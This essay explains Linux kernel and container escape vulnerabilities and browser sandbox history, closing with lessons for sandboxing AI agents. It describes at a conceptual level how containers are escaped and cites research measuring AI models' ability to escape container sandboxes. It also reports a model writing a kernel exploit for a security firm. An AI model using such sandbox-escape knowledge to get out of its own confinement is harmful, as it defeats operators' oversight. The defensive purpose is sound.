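CERT/CC says that the change in memory bypasses checksums and other integrity checks. (A checksum, like fs-verity's digests, changes if the file's contents do.) This is true of any check on the disk itself, such as an examination of a disk image after a break-in. It is less clear for a tool that runs on the affected machine and reads files in the usual way. Such a tool gets the cached pages, so it should find the wrong checksum if it runs while the altered page is in memory, but it will find nothing wrong once the page has gone.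 A tool that rereads a file only when its size or modification time has changed will miss the alteration, since the write updates neither.

Restarting the machine restores the file, but it does not undo what an attacker did as root in the meantime.

### Why a virtual machine confines the damage

Copy Fail works inside a VM or microVM if the VM's own kernel has the flaw. However, CERT/CC says that an attacker cannot use it directly to get from the VM to the host, and that the damage stays within that VM.

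A VM's kernel keeps its own page cache in the memory the host gives it. Hardware enforces the limits of that memory, as it does for ordinary processes, so an attacker can make the VM's kernel write to the wrong page, but only to one within the VM. To write outside the VM, the attacker would need another flaw, for example in the software that runs the VM.

Containers inside a single VM still share a kernel and a page cache, so an attack in a VM that holds fifty customers' containers exposes all fifty. An operator can limit an attack to one customer by giving each customer a separate VM.

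### Dirty Frag and its successors

Administrators who could not update their kernels immediately could block Copy Fail by turning off the affected encryption module or by stopping containers from using it. This closed one route to the page cache. Hyunwoo Kim started from Copy Fail and found two more routes, together named Dirty Frag. According to heise online's *Dirty Frag*, these worked even on machines where administrators had turned off that module.

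Dirty Frag is a pair of kernel flaws (CVE-2026-43284 and CVE-2026-43500) that became public on 7 May 2026, five days early, because someone else published one of them first. One flaw was in the code for IPsec, a set of protocols for encrypting internet traffic, and the other in the code for RxRPC, a protocol used mainly by a network file system. According to the SANS Internet Storm Center, both arose because the kernel decrypted data in place, even though the data could be on a cached page that the sender was only allowed to read.

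On 13 May, in *Linux kernel LPE ("fragnesia", copyfail 3.0)*, James (2026) passed on the disclosure of another flaw in the IPsec code. The kernel marks network data that is on shared pages, and the decryption code checks for this mark to determine whether it must copy the data first. According to the kernel's description of the fix, reproduced in Intruder's *CVE-2026-46300* (2026), a function that joined pieces of data lost the mark, so the decryption code skipped the copy. The repaired function preserves the mark.

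According to Rice's *Copy Fail and Its Descendants* (2026), this mistake was older than the Dirty Frag patch, but the patch made it exploitable. Similarly, on Ubuntu, a stronger check in the main kernel had turned an old exception into a vulnerability. A week later, Kim announced a patch for further variants of Dirty Frag in *Linux kernel* (2026), a message to a security mailing list.

Rice attributes the whole family to kernel code that changes data in place without checking whether the page is a shared one from the page cache. This explanation fits Copy Fail, Dirty Frag and Fragnesia well, but it fits a fifth flaw, PinTheft, less well. In PinTheft, the kernel tracked a page's ownership incorrectly and kept a reference to the page after freeing it, so a later write could change a file for which the page had since been reused. PinTheft also affected fewer machines, because Arch Linux is the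 only common Linux distribution that includes the vulnerable module by default.

In June, *На диске всё чисто, а root уже взяли* (Antipov, 2026) reported another flaw, this one in the kernel's traffic control code, in a feature that edits network packet headers. It too let an attacker change the cached copy of a setuid program without changing the file on disk. In October, Trend Micro's Zero Day Initiative sent details of another flaw, ZDI-CAN-33367, to public mailing lists before the main kernel had a fix. *Linux Flaws Exposed Before Fixes as Root Exploit Goes Public* (Mascellino, 2026) says it was in a code path the Dirty Frag fix had missed. A Linux support company used the published exploit to become root on current versions of Debian and Ubuntu, among others. The security company Sysdig thought that stopping ordinary users from creating user namespaces should block the exploit, but nobody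 had confirmed this.

Each of these fixes closed one route, and researchers knew roughly where to look for the next. According to Rice, the time between a fix appearing in the kernel's source code and somebody publishing a working exploit has shrunk from weeks to hours. A VM helps even when some routes haven't been found, because whichever part of its kernel makes the faulty write, the page it changes belongs to the VM.

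### A shared file on disk

Copy-on-write can fail on disk as well as in memory. XFS, a widely used Linux file system, can let two files share disk blocks until a program changes one of them. In July 2026 the security company Qualys disclosed RefluXFS (CVE-2026-64600), a race condition in the step that separates the files. A user could make a copy that shared blocks with a protected file, write to the copy, and change the original.

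Qualys' *RefluXFS* (2026) explains that the kernel briefly releases its lock on the file during a write, so another write can give the file a new private block. When the first write resumes, the kernel checks whether the old block is still shared and finds that only one file uses it. The kernel wrongly treats that file as the one being written to, but it is the protected original.

The flaw had existed since Linux 4.11 in 2017. Qualys asked Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, to look for a race condition like Dirty COW. The model found the flaw and wrote a working exploit, which Qualys researchers then reproduced and checked. Qualys knew of no practical workaround, so administrators had to install a corrected kernel and restart.

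RefluXFS writes directly to the disk without using the page cache, so the change survives a restart and a checksum of the file can reveal it long afterwards. But the University of Toronto's *Linux kernel local privilege escalation in XFS (“RefluXFS”)* warns that the file's owner, permissions and timestamps stay the same. A tool that checks only those will miss the change.

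## What does a container still share with its host?

Containers on one machine share a kernel, so they share more than the page cache. Software such as Docker builds each container from several Linux kernel features, which developers wrote separately and which cover different channels. A program in a container can affect or learn about the host through any channel that none of these features covers.

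### Namespaces and control groups

A namespace gives a group of processes its own version of something that would otherwise be the same for the whole machine. Reeves, Tian and colleagues, in *Towards Improving Container Security by Preventing Runtime Escapes* (2021), count eight types. Four of them matter most for the photo organiser from the earlier examples:

- The mount namespace determines which file trees it sees. It finds the container's merged overlay directory and any folders the user has shared, but not the rest of the host's files.
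- The PID namespace gives processes their own identification numbers and hides processes outside the container. The organiser might be process 1 in the container and process 10,050 on the host.
- The network namespace has its own network devices, addresses and ports.
- The user namespace translates user identities, so that root inside the container can be an ordinary user on the host.

The other four cover the machine's name, some forms of communication between processes, the view of control groups and, according to Debian's manual, the clocks that measure time since the machine started. An operator can leave out any of the eight, for example by letting a container use the host's network namespace.

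Namespaces control what a process can see, while control groups, or cgroups, control how much of each resource it can use. *cgroup v2*, part of the Linux kernel documentation, describes a core that arranges processes in a hierarchy and controllers, most of which distribute one type of resource each. An operator can, for instance, limit a container to half of one processor core by allowing it 50,000 microseconds of processor time in every 100,000. Any process the container starts joins the same group, so the container can't get more time by splitting its work among several processes. Cloud companies also use cgroups to calculate bills.

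Containers usually have three more layers of protection:

| Mechanism | What it controls | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Namespaces | Which files, processes, users and network devices a program sees | Kernel data that has no namespace |
| Cgroups | How much processor time, memory and disk activity a group uses | Work the kernel does for the group without charging it |
| Capabilities | Which of root's powers a program has | Anything an ordinary user may do |
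| Seccomp | Which system calls a program can make | Bugs in the calls it allows |
| AppArmor or SELinux | Which files and other objects a program can use | Anything the written policy permits |

*A Measurement Study on Linux Container Security* (Lin, Lei and colleagues, 2018) tested existing exploits against containers. It found that capabilities, seccomp and access policies did more to stop programs from gaining privileges than namespaces and cgroups did, but 11 of the exploits still succeeded. These protections depend on one another, so a weakness in one can undermine the rest.

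### Reading the host through system files

Linux presents much of the kernel's internal data as files, mainly in the directories /proc and /sys. The kernel generates the contents of these files each time a program reads them, rather than storing them on disk, so it has to check whether that program is in a container and adjust the contents accordingly.

In *ContainerLeaks* (2017), Gao, Gu and colleagues looked for files that expose the host's kernel data to containers. They built a tool that read each file twice, from an unprivileged container and from the host. If both reads returned the same kernel data, the file had no effective namespace. They then checked for the same leaks on five commercial cloud services that ran different customers' containers on shared machines. Their table lists 21 files or groups of files, which reveal information such as memory use, processor activity and the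 kernel modules the host has loaded. Most of the leaks found on their own machines also existed on the clouds. One provider had restricted some of the files so that customers saw only the processor cores and memory assigned to them.

Some leaks were bugs in existing namespaces. For example, one file showed the priority of network traffic on each network device, but the code behind it always listed the host's devices without checking the network namespace of the process reading the file. Other leaks exposed data that no namespace covered. Intel processors keep a running count of the energy they use, and the kernel had no separate figure for each container, so every container could read the machine's total.

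Seventeen of the channels could identify a particular host. For example, the kernel generates a random string when it starts, and two containers that read the same string must be on the same machine. A container could also leave a recognisable mark in a few of the files. If it gave a process or timer an unusual name, another container could find that name in the kernel's list. This is one of Lampson's storage channels. It worked even though containers could only read these files, because the kernel updated the list as a side effect of what the container did.

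Read access can also make an attack more damaging. Data centres often install more servers than their power supply could run at full load, assuming that the servers won't all be busy at once. Gao and colleagues showed that an attacker who could read a machine's power use could save heavy work for moments when demand was already high. On eight servers, two well-timed bursts in 3,000 seconds peaked at 1,359 watts, while nine bursts at fixed intervals peaked at 1,280 watts. The experiment did not test whether these peaks would have cut the power.

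Kernel developers quickly patched one of the missing checks (CVE-2017-5967). For the other leaks, Gao and colleagues recommended hiding the files from containers first and adding new namespaces later. Both have partly happened. Container software now hides the kernel's list of timers by default, and Linux has gained a namespace for clocks since 2017. But hiding files one by one relies on a list of exclusions, the approach that Saltzer and Schroeder advised against, and it can break a program that needs a hidden file.

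### Work that no container pays for

Cgroups charge a container for the work of its own processes, but the kernel also does work for a container elsewhere. Gao, Gu and colleagues, in *Houdini’s Escape* (2019), identified four places where that work escapes the container's limits:

- The kernel may start a new program to deal with an event in the container. That program belongs to the kernel's group, not the container's.
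- The kernel may give the work to one of its own permanent threads, which serve the whole machine.
- A system service outside the container, such as the one that keeps logs, may do the work.
- The kernel may do it while handling an interrupt, which is a signal that something needs immediate attention. It charges no group for this time.

Docker uses the host's firewall to keep containers' networks apart, and the kernel checks each packet against the firewall's rules while handling interrupts. On a desktop computer with modest traffic, these checks took about 16% of processor time with 5,000 rules and about 40% with 10,000, and none of that time was counted against the container whose traffic caused them.

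The researchers tried five such cases in Docker, on that desktop computer and a dedicated Amazon server. In the most extreme case, a container consumed about 200 times its limit. Some programs in neighbouring containers lost 95% of their performance. These are the worst results for particular workloads, but they show that a cgroup limit does not guarantee protection for neighbouring containers.

Version 2 of cgroups solves part of this problem. When a program changes a file, the kernel often writes the change to disk later, and version 2 can count that work against the container that made the change. This doesn't help if a different container keeps asking the kernel to save everyone's changes immediately, because the work still counts against the containers that made them. Counting it against the container that asked would be unfair in other cases, so Gao and colleagues suggest limiting how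 often a container can make such requests. In *Securing Containers in Multi Tenant Environment via Augmenting Linux Control Groups*, a summary of a later project, Gao reports that developers have also fixed multiple vulnerabilities in container software. A general solution would have to trace all work back to whoever caused it, which would take a lot of development and slow the kernel down.

### Two hundred weaknesses in five layers

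Jarkas, Ko and colleagues (2025), in *A Container Security Survey*, collected weaknesses from the whole set of software and hardware that containers depend on. Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape*, who drew on the survey to design tests for AI models, put its count at over 200 and list its five layers:

- orchestration, meaning software such as Kubernetes that manages containers across many machines
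- the applications inside the containers
- the engine and runtime, which create and run containers
- the host and its kernel
- the hardware.

*A Systematic Mapping Study on Risks and Vulnerabilities in Software Containers* (Sroor, Das and colleagues, 2025) sorts container weaknesses into 47 categories and 11 attack vectors, with an emphasis on clouds that many customers share. Only some of these weaknesses let a program escape the container. A flaw in a web application, for instance, may give an attacker control of the container and nothing else.

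Reeves and colleagues found 59 vulnerabilities published for 11 container runtimes between January 2016 and March 2021, of which 28 had a public exploit. Thirteen of these 28 led to an escape, through nine different exploits. All nine worked because something belonging to the host had become reachable from inside the container. The sample leaves out flaws whose exploits stayed private, but later cases follow the same pattern.

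### What the escapes left shared

Docker runs containers using several programs, including containerd, which manages images and containers, and runc, which sets up and starts each container. Both need extensive powers on the host, so a bug in either can expose more than a bug in an ordinary program.

In 2020 containerd left a socket within reach of some containers (CVE-2020-15257). Programs exchange messages through sockets, and this one accepted instructions to start new processes. NCC Group's *Abstract Shimmer* explains that most local sockets have a path in the file system, so a container with its own file tree generally can't reach the host's. The one in containerd was an abstract socket, which has a name but no path. Linux ties abstract sockets to the network namespace instead, so a container that used the host's network could connect to the containerd socket even though its file tree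 was separate.

The socket had its own check, but according to Karp (2020) in *CVE-2020-15257*, it confirmed only that the connecting program was running as root. Without a user namespace, root in a container has the same user number as root on the host, so a program running as root in the container passed the check. Versions 1.3.9 and 1.4.3 of containerd replaced the abstract socket with one that has a file path. Operators also had to restart their containers, because those already running kept the old socket.

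CVE-2024-21626, a flaw in runc, let containers inherit a file descriptor, the handle a program holds after opening a file or directory. While setting up a container, runc opened a host directory and failed to close the handle before the container's own program started. Palo Alto Networks' *Container Escape* describes how a malicious image could use the handle to make a host directory its working directory and reach the host's files. The mount namespace hid the host's file tree from programs that looked for it by name, but it didn't revoke access through handles that were already open. Landlock likewise doesn't revoke access to files that a program opened before entering its sandbox. The corrected runc closes its handles before the container's program starts and checks that the working directory is inside the container.

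Three more runc flaws, made public in November 2025, each let a container get around runc's limits on writing to the files in /proc. The first, CVE-2025-31133, was in the step that hides sensitive system files from containers. According to GitLab's *CVE-2025-31133* (2025), the runtime hides each file by mounting something else on top of it. For this, runc used the null device, an empty pseudo-file, which it took from the container's own file tree. According to Sarai's *runc container breakouts via procfs writes* (2025), if an attacker had replaced the null device with a link to another kernel file, runc made that file writable, and if the device was missing, runc ignored the error and hid nothing.

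CVE-2025-52565 was much the same mistake in the way runc set up a container's console. CVE-2025-52881 let an attacker redirect runc's own writes, including the label that determines which AppArmor or SELinux rules apply to the container. The attacker could send this write to a file where it had no effect, which left the container without the right restrictions, or to a setting that affected the whole host.

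These writes were dangerous because many kernel settings have no namespace, and some of them control programs that the kernel starts in response to events such as crashes. Those programs run on the host with full privileges, outside any container. In the accounting study, such programs also ran outside any container's limits.

In all three flaws, runc followed a name in a file tree that the container could influence, without making sure that it still led to the expected file. The developers audited every place where runc writes and released more than 20 patches that deeply changed how it handles such names. They had discussed the possibility of a flaw like CVE-2025-52881 at conferences, but the flaw was disclosed before they finished a broader fix. To exploit any of the three, an attacker had to get someone to start a container with unusual mount settings, so operators who ran only trusted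 images were not exposed. CNCF's *runc container breakout vulnerabilities* (2025) warns that on a machine managed by Kubernetes, an escape could give an attacker control of all the other containers there, and possibly of the whole cluster.

NVIDIA's Container Toolkit, which gives containers access to graphics processors, had a different kind of flaw (CVE-2025-23266), which NVIDIA fixed in July 2025. When a container starts, the toolkit runs a helper program on the host with full privileges. The helper accepted settings from the container's image, so whoever made the image could influence a privileged program on the host. Stronger isolation of the container would not have prevented this, because the helper ran outside the container.

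### User namespaces as a second barrier

When Reeves and colleagues ran their nine escape exploits against containers with user namespaces, seven failed. Most of the host's files and sockets belong to the real root, and user namespaces had made the container's root an ordinary user with no rights over them. Sarai recommends the same protection against the first two flaws of November 2025. He recommends running runc itself without root's powers to protect against CVE-2025-52881, because neither AppArmor nor SELinux can stop the full attack. The developers of LXC, an older container system, consider containers without user namespaces fundamentally insecure, so they don't treat escapes from them as security flaws.

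User namespaces also carry a risk, because the overlay attacks described earlier depended on ordinary users being able to create them. An operator can keep the protection and avoid that risk by setting up each container's namespace and stopping the programs inside from creating more.

### Settings that hand over the host

People configure many containers in ways that let the programs inside control the host without escaping. The best-known example is mounting the container engine's socket inside a container. People often do this because tools that build or monitor containers have to give the engine instructions. But a program that can instruct the engine can also have it start another container with whatever access to the host the program requests. Under containerd's threat model, access to its socket is equivalent to being root, and whatever an authorised caller does with that access is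 intended behaviour.

Mounting the socket read-only stops the container from deleting or replacing the socket file, but the container can still connect to it and send instructions. A policy meant to allow reading but block writing therefore doesn't create that asymmetry for sockets.

Privileged mode, which removes most of a container's restrictions at once, has a similar effect, as does a writable mount of the host's system directories. Marchand and colleagues include all of these among their easier tasks, which they estimate a security professional could solve in under 30 minutes. They say such settings are common in developers' tools and in quickly built prototypes of AI agents. Sharing the host's network is less drastic, but it exposed containerd's socket in 2020. Karp passes on the maintainers' strong advice against sharing any namespace with the host. No software update can correct these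 settings, so somebody has to notice them and decide that the container can do without them.

### Containers, gVisor and microVMs

A user-space kernel puts another layer between the program and the host's kernel. Google's gVisor, the best-known example, runs as an ordinary program on the host and handles the container's system calls itself, with its own code for files, processes and networking. It still needs the host's kernel for some things, but it uses a much smaller set of calls, so the container usually can't reach a bug in an obscure part of that kernel. *SecQuant*, a study that measures the host kernel's exposure to containers, notes that the protection depends on how well the runtime controls these calls, and examines which ones still pass through to the host.

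A microVM shares less with its host than a container does, because the program inside has its own kernel. Firecracker, Amazon's software for running microVMs, simulates only a few simple devices, so an attacker has less code to search for mistakes.

| | Container | gVisor | MicroVM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who answers the program's system calls | The host's kernel | gVisor, with some help from the host's kernel | The microVM's own kernel |
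| System information the program reads | The host's, unless a namespace or mask covers it | Mostly gVisor's own | The microVM's own |
| What can fail and let the program out | The host's kernel, the runtime or the settings | gVisor, the host calls it uses or the settings | The virtualization software, the processor or the settings |
| A writable folder shared from the host | Passed through | Passed through | Passed through |
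| Permitted internet access | Passed through | Passed through | Passed through |
| Processor and memory hardware | Shared | Shared | Shared |

Both alternatives have had bugs too. The 59 vulnerabilities that Reeves and colleagues collected include three in gVisor and five in Kata Containers, which runs containers inside small virtual machines. Docker had 19, but it has far more users and attracts more scrutiny, so the totals don't measure how safe each one is.

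Ordinary containers are popular because they are fast and compatible with most software. According to Marchand and colleagues, companies that run AI models at very large scale typically use microVMs or user-space kernels, while many open-source agents and developers' own tools use standard Docker containers.

The lower rows of the table are the same for all three designs because they cover the operator's decisions, or hardware that any program on the machine has to use. If the user shares the original photo folder with the photo organiser and gives it internet access, it can rotate the photos or upload them to a stranger, whether it runs in a container, gVisor or a microVM. A microVM protects the host's kernel from the organiser, but it doesn't protect the photos the user has shared.

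## Why did browser sandboxes stop some harms years before others?

A browser runs code written by strangers whenever its user opens a web page, and a document viewer does much the same with files that arrive by email. The developers of both began to sandbox that code in the 2000s, but with each new sandbox they closed some channels and knowingly left others open. Which channels they closed first depended mostly on what attackers were doing at the time and on how much existing software each restriction would break.

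| Year | Sandbox | What it was meant to stop | What it left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | Flash Player's local sandboxes | A local file both reading the disk and using the network | Either one alone |
| 2006 | Protected Mode in Internet Explorer 7 | Changing the user's files | Reading files, using the network |
| 2008 | Chromium's renderer sandbox | Reading or changing the user's files | Other websites' data, plug-ins |
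| 2010 | Protected Mode in Adobe Reader X | Changing the user's files | Reading files, using the network |
| 2012 | Internet Explorer 10 and Reader XI | Reading most of the user's files | Exceptions for older add-ons and for searches |
| 2018 | Site Isolation in Chrome | Reading other websites' data | Images and scripts from other sites |

### Internet Explorer restricted writing first

Protected Mode, which Microsoft introduced with Windows Vista, relies on integrity levels, labels that Windows attaches to processes and to objects such as files. Most programs and files have the medium level, but Protected Mode runs the browser at the low level. According to Microsoft's *Event 1037*, Windows compares the levels before it checks ordinary permissions, so the browser can't change a medium-level file even if the user has permission to change it.

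Friedman's *Protected Mode in Vista IE7* describes how the browser kept working without most of its write access. It had its own low-level folders for cached pages, cookies and history. If an add-on tried to change a file in certain other folders, a compatibility layer redirected the change to a private copy, much as an overlay file system does. Windows refused writes anywhere else. To install software or save a download to the user's documents, the browser had to go through a broker, a separate process with more authority, which usually asked the user first.

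None of this stopped the browser from reading the user's files. *The Security Architecture of the Chromium Browser* (Barth, Jackson and Reis, 2008) pointed out that an attacker who took over Internet Explorer could still read confidential documents and send them away. Sandbox B in the earlier example also let the photo organiser read files and send data out.

Microsoft deliberately left reading unblocked by default. Windows has separate rules for writing to, reading and executing objects at a higher integrity level. Microsoft's *Windows Integrity Mechanism Design* says that writing is blocked by default, while blocking reading is an option that Windows uses to protect the memory of other processes. The main aim was to prevent tampering. Microsoft's *What is the Windows Integrity Mechanism?* explains that Windows programs constantly share information, for example through copy and paste, and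 that rigid barriers would have caused serious compatibility problems. The same document warns that the mechanism "is not intended as an application sandbox".

Microsoft restricted reading six years later, with Enhanced Protected Mode in Internet Explorer 10. According to IBM, one goal was to deal with the theft of personal information that the original mode had left possible. The new mode ran the browser in an AppContainer, a Windows 8 feature that limits both reading and writing. Toolbars and other add-ons loaded only if they were compatible with it. The mode was off by default on the Windows 8.1 desktop, according to Microsoft's *Enhanced Protected Mode add-on compatibility*, so many users didn't get its limits on reading.

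### Chromium split the browser in two

Chromium is the open-source browser on which Google based Chrome. Earlier browsers generally ran as a single program, so a bug in any part could give an attacker the powers of the whole. Chromium's designers divided the work between two kinds of process. A renderer turns a page's code into a picture, and contains the complicated parts that had produced many past bugs, such as the JavaScript interpreter and the image decoders. The browser process looks after files, cookies, saved passwords, the screen and the network. (Barth and colleagues call it the "browser kernel", but it is separate from the operating system's kernel.)

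On Windows, the sandbox restricts a renderer's credentials so that it fails almost every access check, for both reading and writing. The renderer has to send a message to the browser process instead. For example, when a user uploads a photo, the browser process displays a file-selection window and treats the user's choice as permission for that renderer to upload that file, without a separate security prompt. Downloads go to a designated folder, and the browser process rejects file names that could give the renderer more power.

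Chromium could restrict file reading from the start partly because web pages had never had free access to local files. The file window covered their main legitimate need. Plug-ins such as Flash Player needed much more access, so Chromium ran them outside the sandbox by default, with all of the user's privileges. Lecture slides by Reis (2019) list moving Flash and PDF handling into the sandbox among later improvements. The sandbox also failed to protect USB sticks that used FAT32, because that file system doesn't record permissions for Windows to check.

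To estimate the benefit, Barth and colleagues took 129 vulnerabilities that the makers of Internet Explorer, Firefox and Safari had fixed in one year and worked out where each would have occurred in Chromium. Of the 54 that let an attacker run arbitrary code, 38 would have been inside the sandboxed renderer. This gave a reason to put the boundary around the renderer, although it was a projection from published flaws in other browsers, made by people who had worked on Chrome.

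Chromium's design aimed mainly to stop an attacker from installing malware that outlasts the browsing session, recording what the user types in other programs, and stealing files. It did not try to protect one website from another. Chromium left the renderer to enforce the same-origin policy, the browser rule that stops a page from reading another website's data. An attacker who took over a renderer could therefore obtain the cookies and saved passwords of every site. Cookies often prove that a user has logged in, so an attacker with a stolen cookie can often get into the account without the password.

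A bug that the developers found before the first public release illustrates the difference. The renderer wrongly let a page fetch and read material from elsewhere. The browser process blocked requests for files on the user's disk, but it allowed requests to other websites because pages routinely load images and style sheets from them. It could not tell a legitimate request to another site from a malicious one without knowing more about the page, and Barth and colleagues had chosen to keep its checks simple and to avoid breaking existing websites.

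### Adobe Reader put speed before completeness

In 2010 Adobe Reader, a PDF viewer, was one of attackers' main targets on Windows. Krebs on Security (2010) cites an estimate by the security company McAfee that about 28% of known exploits in the first quarter targeted it. Adobe consulted experts from Microsoft and Google and released Reader X that November. Reader X handled PDFs in a process with few privileges and used a broker for actions outside the sandbox.

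Chromium had already shown that a sandbox could restrict reading, but Reader X restricted only writing. eWeek's *Adobe Reader X Sandboxing Security Technology Arrives* reported that Adobe planned to cover read-only activity in a future release. The Reader X sandbox did not prevent reading files, using the network, or reading and changing the clipboard. Adobe's engineers published these limitations, and Greamo, who worked for a security vendor and was arguing for more comprehensive products, repeats them in *Assessing the Adobe Reader X Sandbox*.

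An Adobe spokesperson explained to Prince (2010), in *Adobe Reader X Security Sandbox Expected to Come in Weeks*, that the company had set its priorities to give users the most effective protection as fast as possible. Blocking writes was a reasonable first step. Didier Stevens, a researcher who had found several flaws in Reader, expected the new sandbox to stop most known PDF malware.

Reader XI added restrictions on reading in 2012 to prevent the theft of sensitive data. According to SecurityWeek, Adobe said at the time that it had seen no real attacks that broke out of the Reader X sandbox. This was good evidence that the sandbox stopped malware that needed to change the computer, but weaker evidence that it stopped theft, because an attacker could read files and send them elsewhere without breaking out.

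The newer restriction still has exceptions. Adobe's *Sandbox Protections* says that the sandboxed process can read the files it needs to run and the PDFs that the user opens, but not most other files in the user's personal folders. The restriction relies on folder permissions, so it doesn't protect a folder that every user of the computer may read. Adobe found no secure way to support searches across the disk, so if the user agrees to one, the program suspends its read restrictions until it restarts. Adobe's *Protected View and Protected Mode overview* says that, by default, Protected Mode is on in the free Reader but off in Acrobat Pro.

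### Flash allowed files or the network, but not both

Flash Player, Adobe's software for animations, games and video, addressed the same danger earlier. From version 8, it put each Flash file that a user opened from disk into one of several local sandboxes. One sandbox let the file read other local files but not use the network, and another let it use the network but not read local files. These two sandboxes allowed either permission but not the combination.

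The rule required the network block to be complete, and Adobe stated in its documentation that it was. But in *Bypassing Flash's local-with-filesystem Sandbox* (2011), a post on the blog xs-sniper, Google security engineer Billy Rios reported a way for a file in the first sandbox to send data to a remote server. LinuxSecurity's *Adobe Flash Sandbox Security Busted by Researcher* describes the restrictions as covering calls to JavaScript and ordinary web requests. In *Adobe Flash Sandbox Bypassed by Security Researcher*, Prince (2011) quotes Rios's objection that this is not the same as being unable to communicate with the network "in any way".

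A single gap could defeat the rule because the file could already read the disk. The finding did not affect Adobe's separate sandboxes for Reader X and for Flash Player in Chrome, according to Dark Reading's *Security Researcher Defeats Adobe Flash Sandbox*. But the local sandbox failed again in 2016. NCC Group's *Flash local-with-filesystem Bypass in navigateToURL* describes two more flaws (CVE-2016-4178 and CVE-2016-4277). NCC Group rated both as low risk, and Adobe fixed them.

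### How Spectre forced browsers to separate websites

Chromium's sandbox left websites' data exposed because pages from different sites could share a renderer. Chromium used roughly one renderer per tab, but a page can contain frames from several sites, such as a news article with an advertisement. An attacker could put a frame from a targeted site in a malicious page, and both would run in the same renderer, separated only by the renderer's own checks.

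Google's engineers were already working on a remedy when researchers disclosed Spectre in January 2018. Spectre exploits the way processors save time by guessing which instruction comes next instead of waiting for the value that determines it. If a guess is wrong, the processor discards the results of the instructions it ran, but the data it fetched may remain in its cache, a small, fast memory. A program can time different reads to work out which data the processor fetched, and from that infer a value it had no permission to read. This is a covert channel of the kind Lampson described.

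JavaScript on a web page could do this, so an attacker no longer needed to find a bug in the browser to read other data in the same process. Browser makers tried two other defences. The first was to make the clocks available to web pages less precise, in some cases to one millisecond, and to turn off a memory-sharing feature that programs could use as a clock. Reis, Moshchuk and Oskov (2019) object in *Site Isolation* that attackers can build other clocks or amplify the signal, and that legitimate applications such as AutoCAD relied on the memory-sharing feature. The second was to change how browsers compile JavaScript, to make the processor less likely to touch forbidden data while guessing. This slowed some workloads by up to 15% and could not cover every variant.

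Site Isolation instead keeps other sites' data out of a page's process, in case the page can read everything there. Each renderer process handles only one site. When a page contains a frame from another site, a second renderer draws the frame and the browser combines the results. The browser process gives a renderer only its own site's cookies and passwords, and tries to filter out other sites' private documents and data before they reach it. The older sandbox is still necessary because, as Chromium's *Site Isolation* explains, it protects local files and devices, while Site Isolation protects other websites.

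The change took almost 450,000 lines of code. Reis and colleagues measured its cost over two weeks in October 2018, by comparing equal-sized groups of Chrome users on Windows with and without it:

| | Without Site Isolation | With Site Isolation |
|---|---|---|
| Renderer processes, median | 4.4 | 6.2 |
| Memory per renderer, median | 87.2 MB | 42.3 MB |
| Total browser memory, median | 610 MB | 685 MB |
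| Total browser memory, 99th percentile | 5,777 MB | 6,274 MB |

Total memory use rose by 9–13%, much less than the number of processes did, because each process was smaller. Pages took at most 2.25% longer to start showing content, though going back to an earlier page slowed down more. The Chrome team accepted the extra memory use and delay because Spectre was serious and the alternatives were weak. Site Isolation let them restore the precise clocks and remove the changes to the JavaScript compiler.

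Chromium's *Site Isolation Design Document* says Chrome 67 turned the feature on for all sites on desktop computers. Phones have less memory, and Chrome 77 on Android isolated only sites where users log in. Mozilla began rolling out its own version for Firefox in May 2021. The Hacker News (2021) quotes Mozilla's Anny Gakhokidze as saying that separate processes were the only way to get the necessary protection.

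Site Isolation also leaves gaps, mostly for compatibility. It treats two addresses under the same registered domain as one site, because up to 13.4% of page loads use a feature that can let such pages share data. Web pages may also include images, scripts and video from other sites, so these still enter the page's process. Site Isolation relies on the operating system and the hardware to keep processes apart, and some attacks related to Spectre can undermine that separation.

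Reis and colleagues found that Site Isolation would mitigate 94 bugs, reported between 2014 and 2018, that let one site read another's pages. Chrome received nine reports of such bugs in the six months before Site Isolation launched and two in the six months after. These numbers are small, but the kinds of bugs people reported also changed. Fourteen reports in the later period concerned images or other media that Site Isolation did not protect, and five concerned timing signals between processes.

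### Why attackers turned to the permitted messages

A sandboxed renderer can do almost nothing without sending messages to the browser process. The sandbox can't block all of these messages without breaking the browser, and the process that receives them has the privileges an attacker wants. Once the sandbox blocks direct access to files and devices, the few remaining ways to escape include mistakes in how the browser process handles messages and flaws in the operating system's kernel.

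In the 2008 study, 11 of the flaws that allowed arbitrary code to run would have been in the browser process, and 8 of those came from passing badly checked input to the operating system. More sandboxing would not have helped much, because the browser has to pass that input on at some point. Stevens expected a similar problem in Reader, telling Krebs on Security in 2010 that the broker could be the weakest link because an attacker who misled it could still get access.

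Site Isolation gave the browser process even more to check. An attacker who controls a renderer can make it misreport which site it represents and request another site's cookies, so the browser process has to check each request against its own records. Every browser feature that handles a site's data needs such a check. In PortSwigger's *Confining untrustworthy code*, Oskov says the team had recently fixed ways around Site Isolation in payment handling, WebSockets (a method of keeping a connection open) and several other features.

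In March 2025 Google fixed a flaw in Mojo, the system that Chrome's processes use to exchange messages. MITRE's *CVE-2025-2783* (2025) says that Mojo on Windows could provide an incorrect handle, a reference to a resource such as a file or another process, which allowed an escape from the sandbox. The security company Kaspersky traced the flaw to an oversight involving pseudo handles, special values whose meaning depends on which process or thread uses them. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chrome Zero-Day Actively Exploited in Attacks by Mem3nt0 mori* reports that the flaw let attackers run code in the browser process. Before the fix, they had used it against universities, government agencies and other organisations, mainly in Russia and Belarus.

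This could happen without the renderer's restrictions failing. The container flaw in runc that left a host directory open was similar, because a handle also gave access that the usual checks would have refused. Google fixed the Chrome flaw in version 134.0.6998.177. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Known Exploited Vulnerabilities CVE-2025-2783* warns that it could affect other browsers built on Chromium, such as Microsoft Edge and Opera. Firefox's developers then found a related flaw in their own browser (CVE-2025-2857).

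### What carries over to AI agents

Chromium's designers assumed that an attacker would eventually control the renderer, so they put the important checks in the separate browser process. An agent's sandbox can likewise keep passwords and network rules outside the environment where the agent runs commands. The services that act on the agent's requests then deserve the most testing, as the browser process does. Site Isolation also suggests running jobs that involve different people's secrets in separate environments, since a check inside a shared environment may fail.

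However, a browser's task is much easier to define than an agent's. Web standards describe what a page may do, and Chromium's developers could run over 10,000 compatibility tests and visit the 500 most popular websites to see what their restrictions broke. An agent may edit a spreadsheet and then install unfamiliar software. Its operator can't list the necessary operations as precisely, and is likely to allow more than any one job needs.

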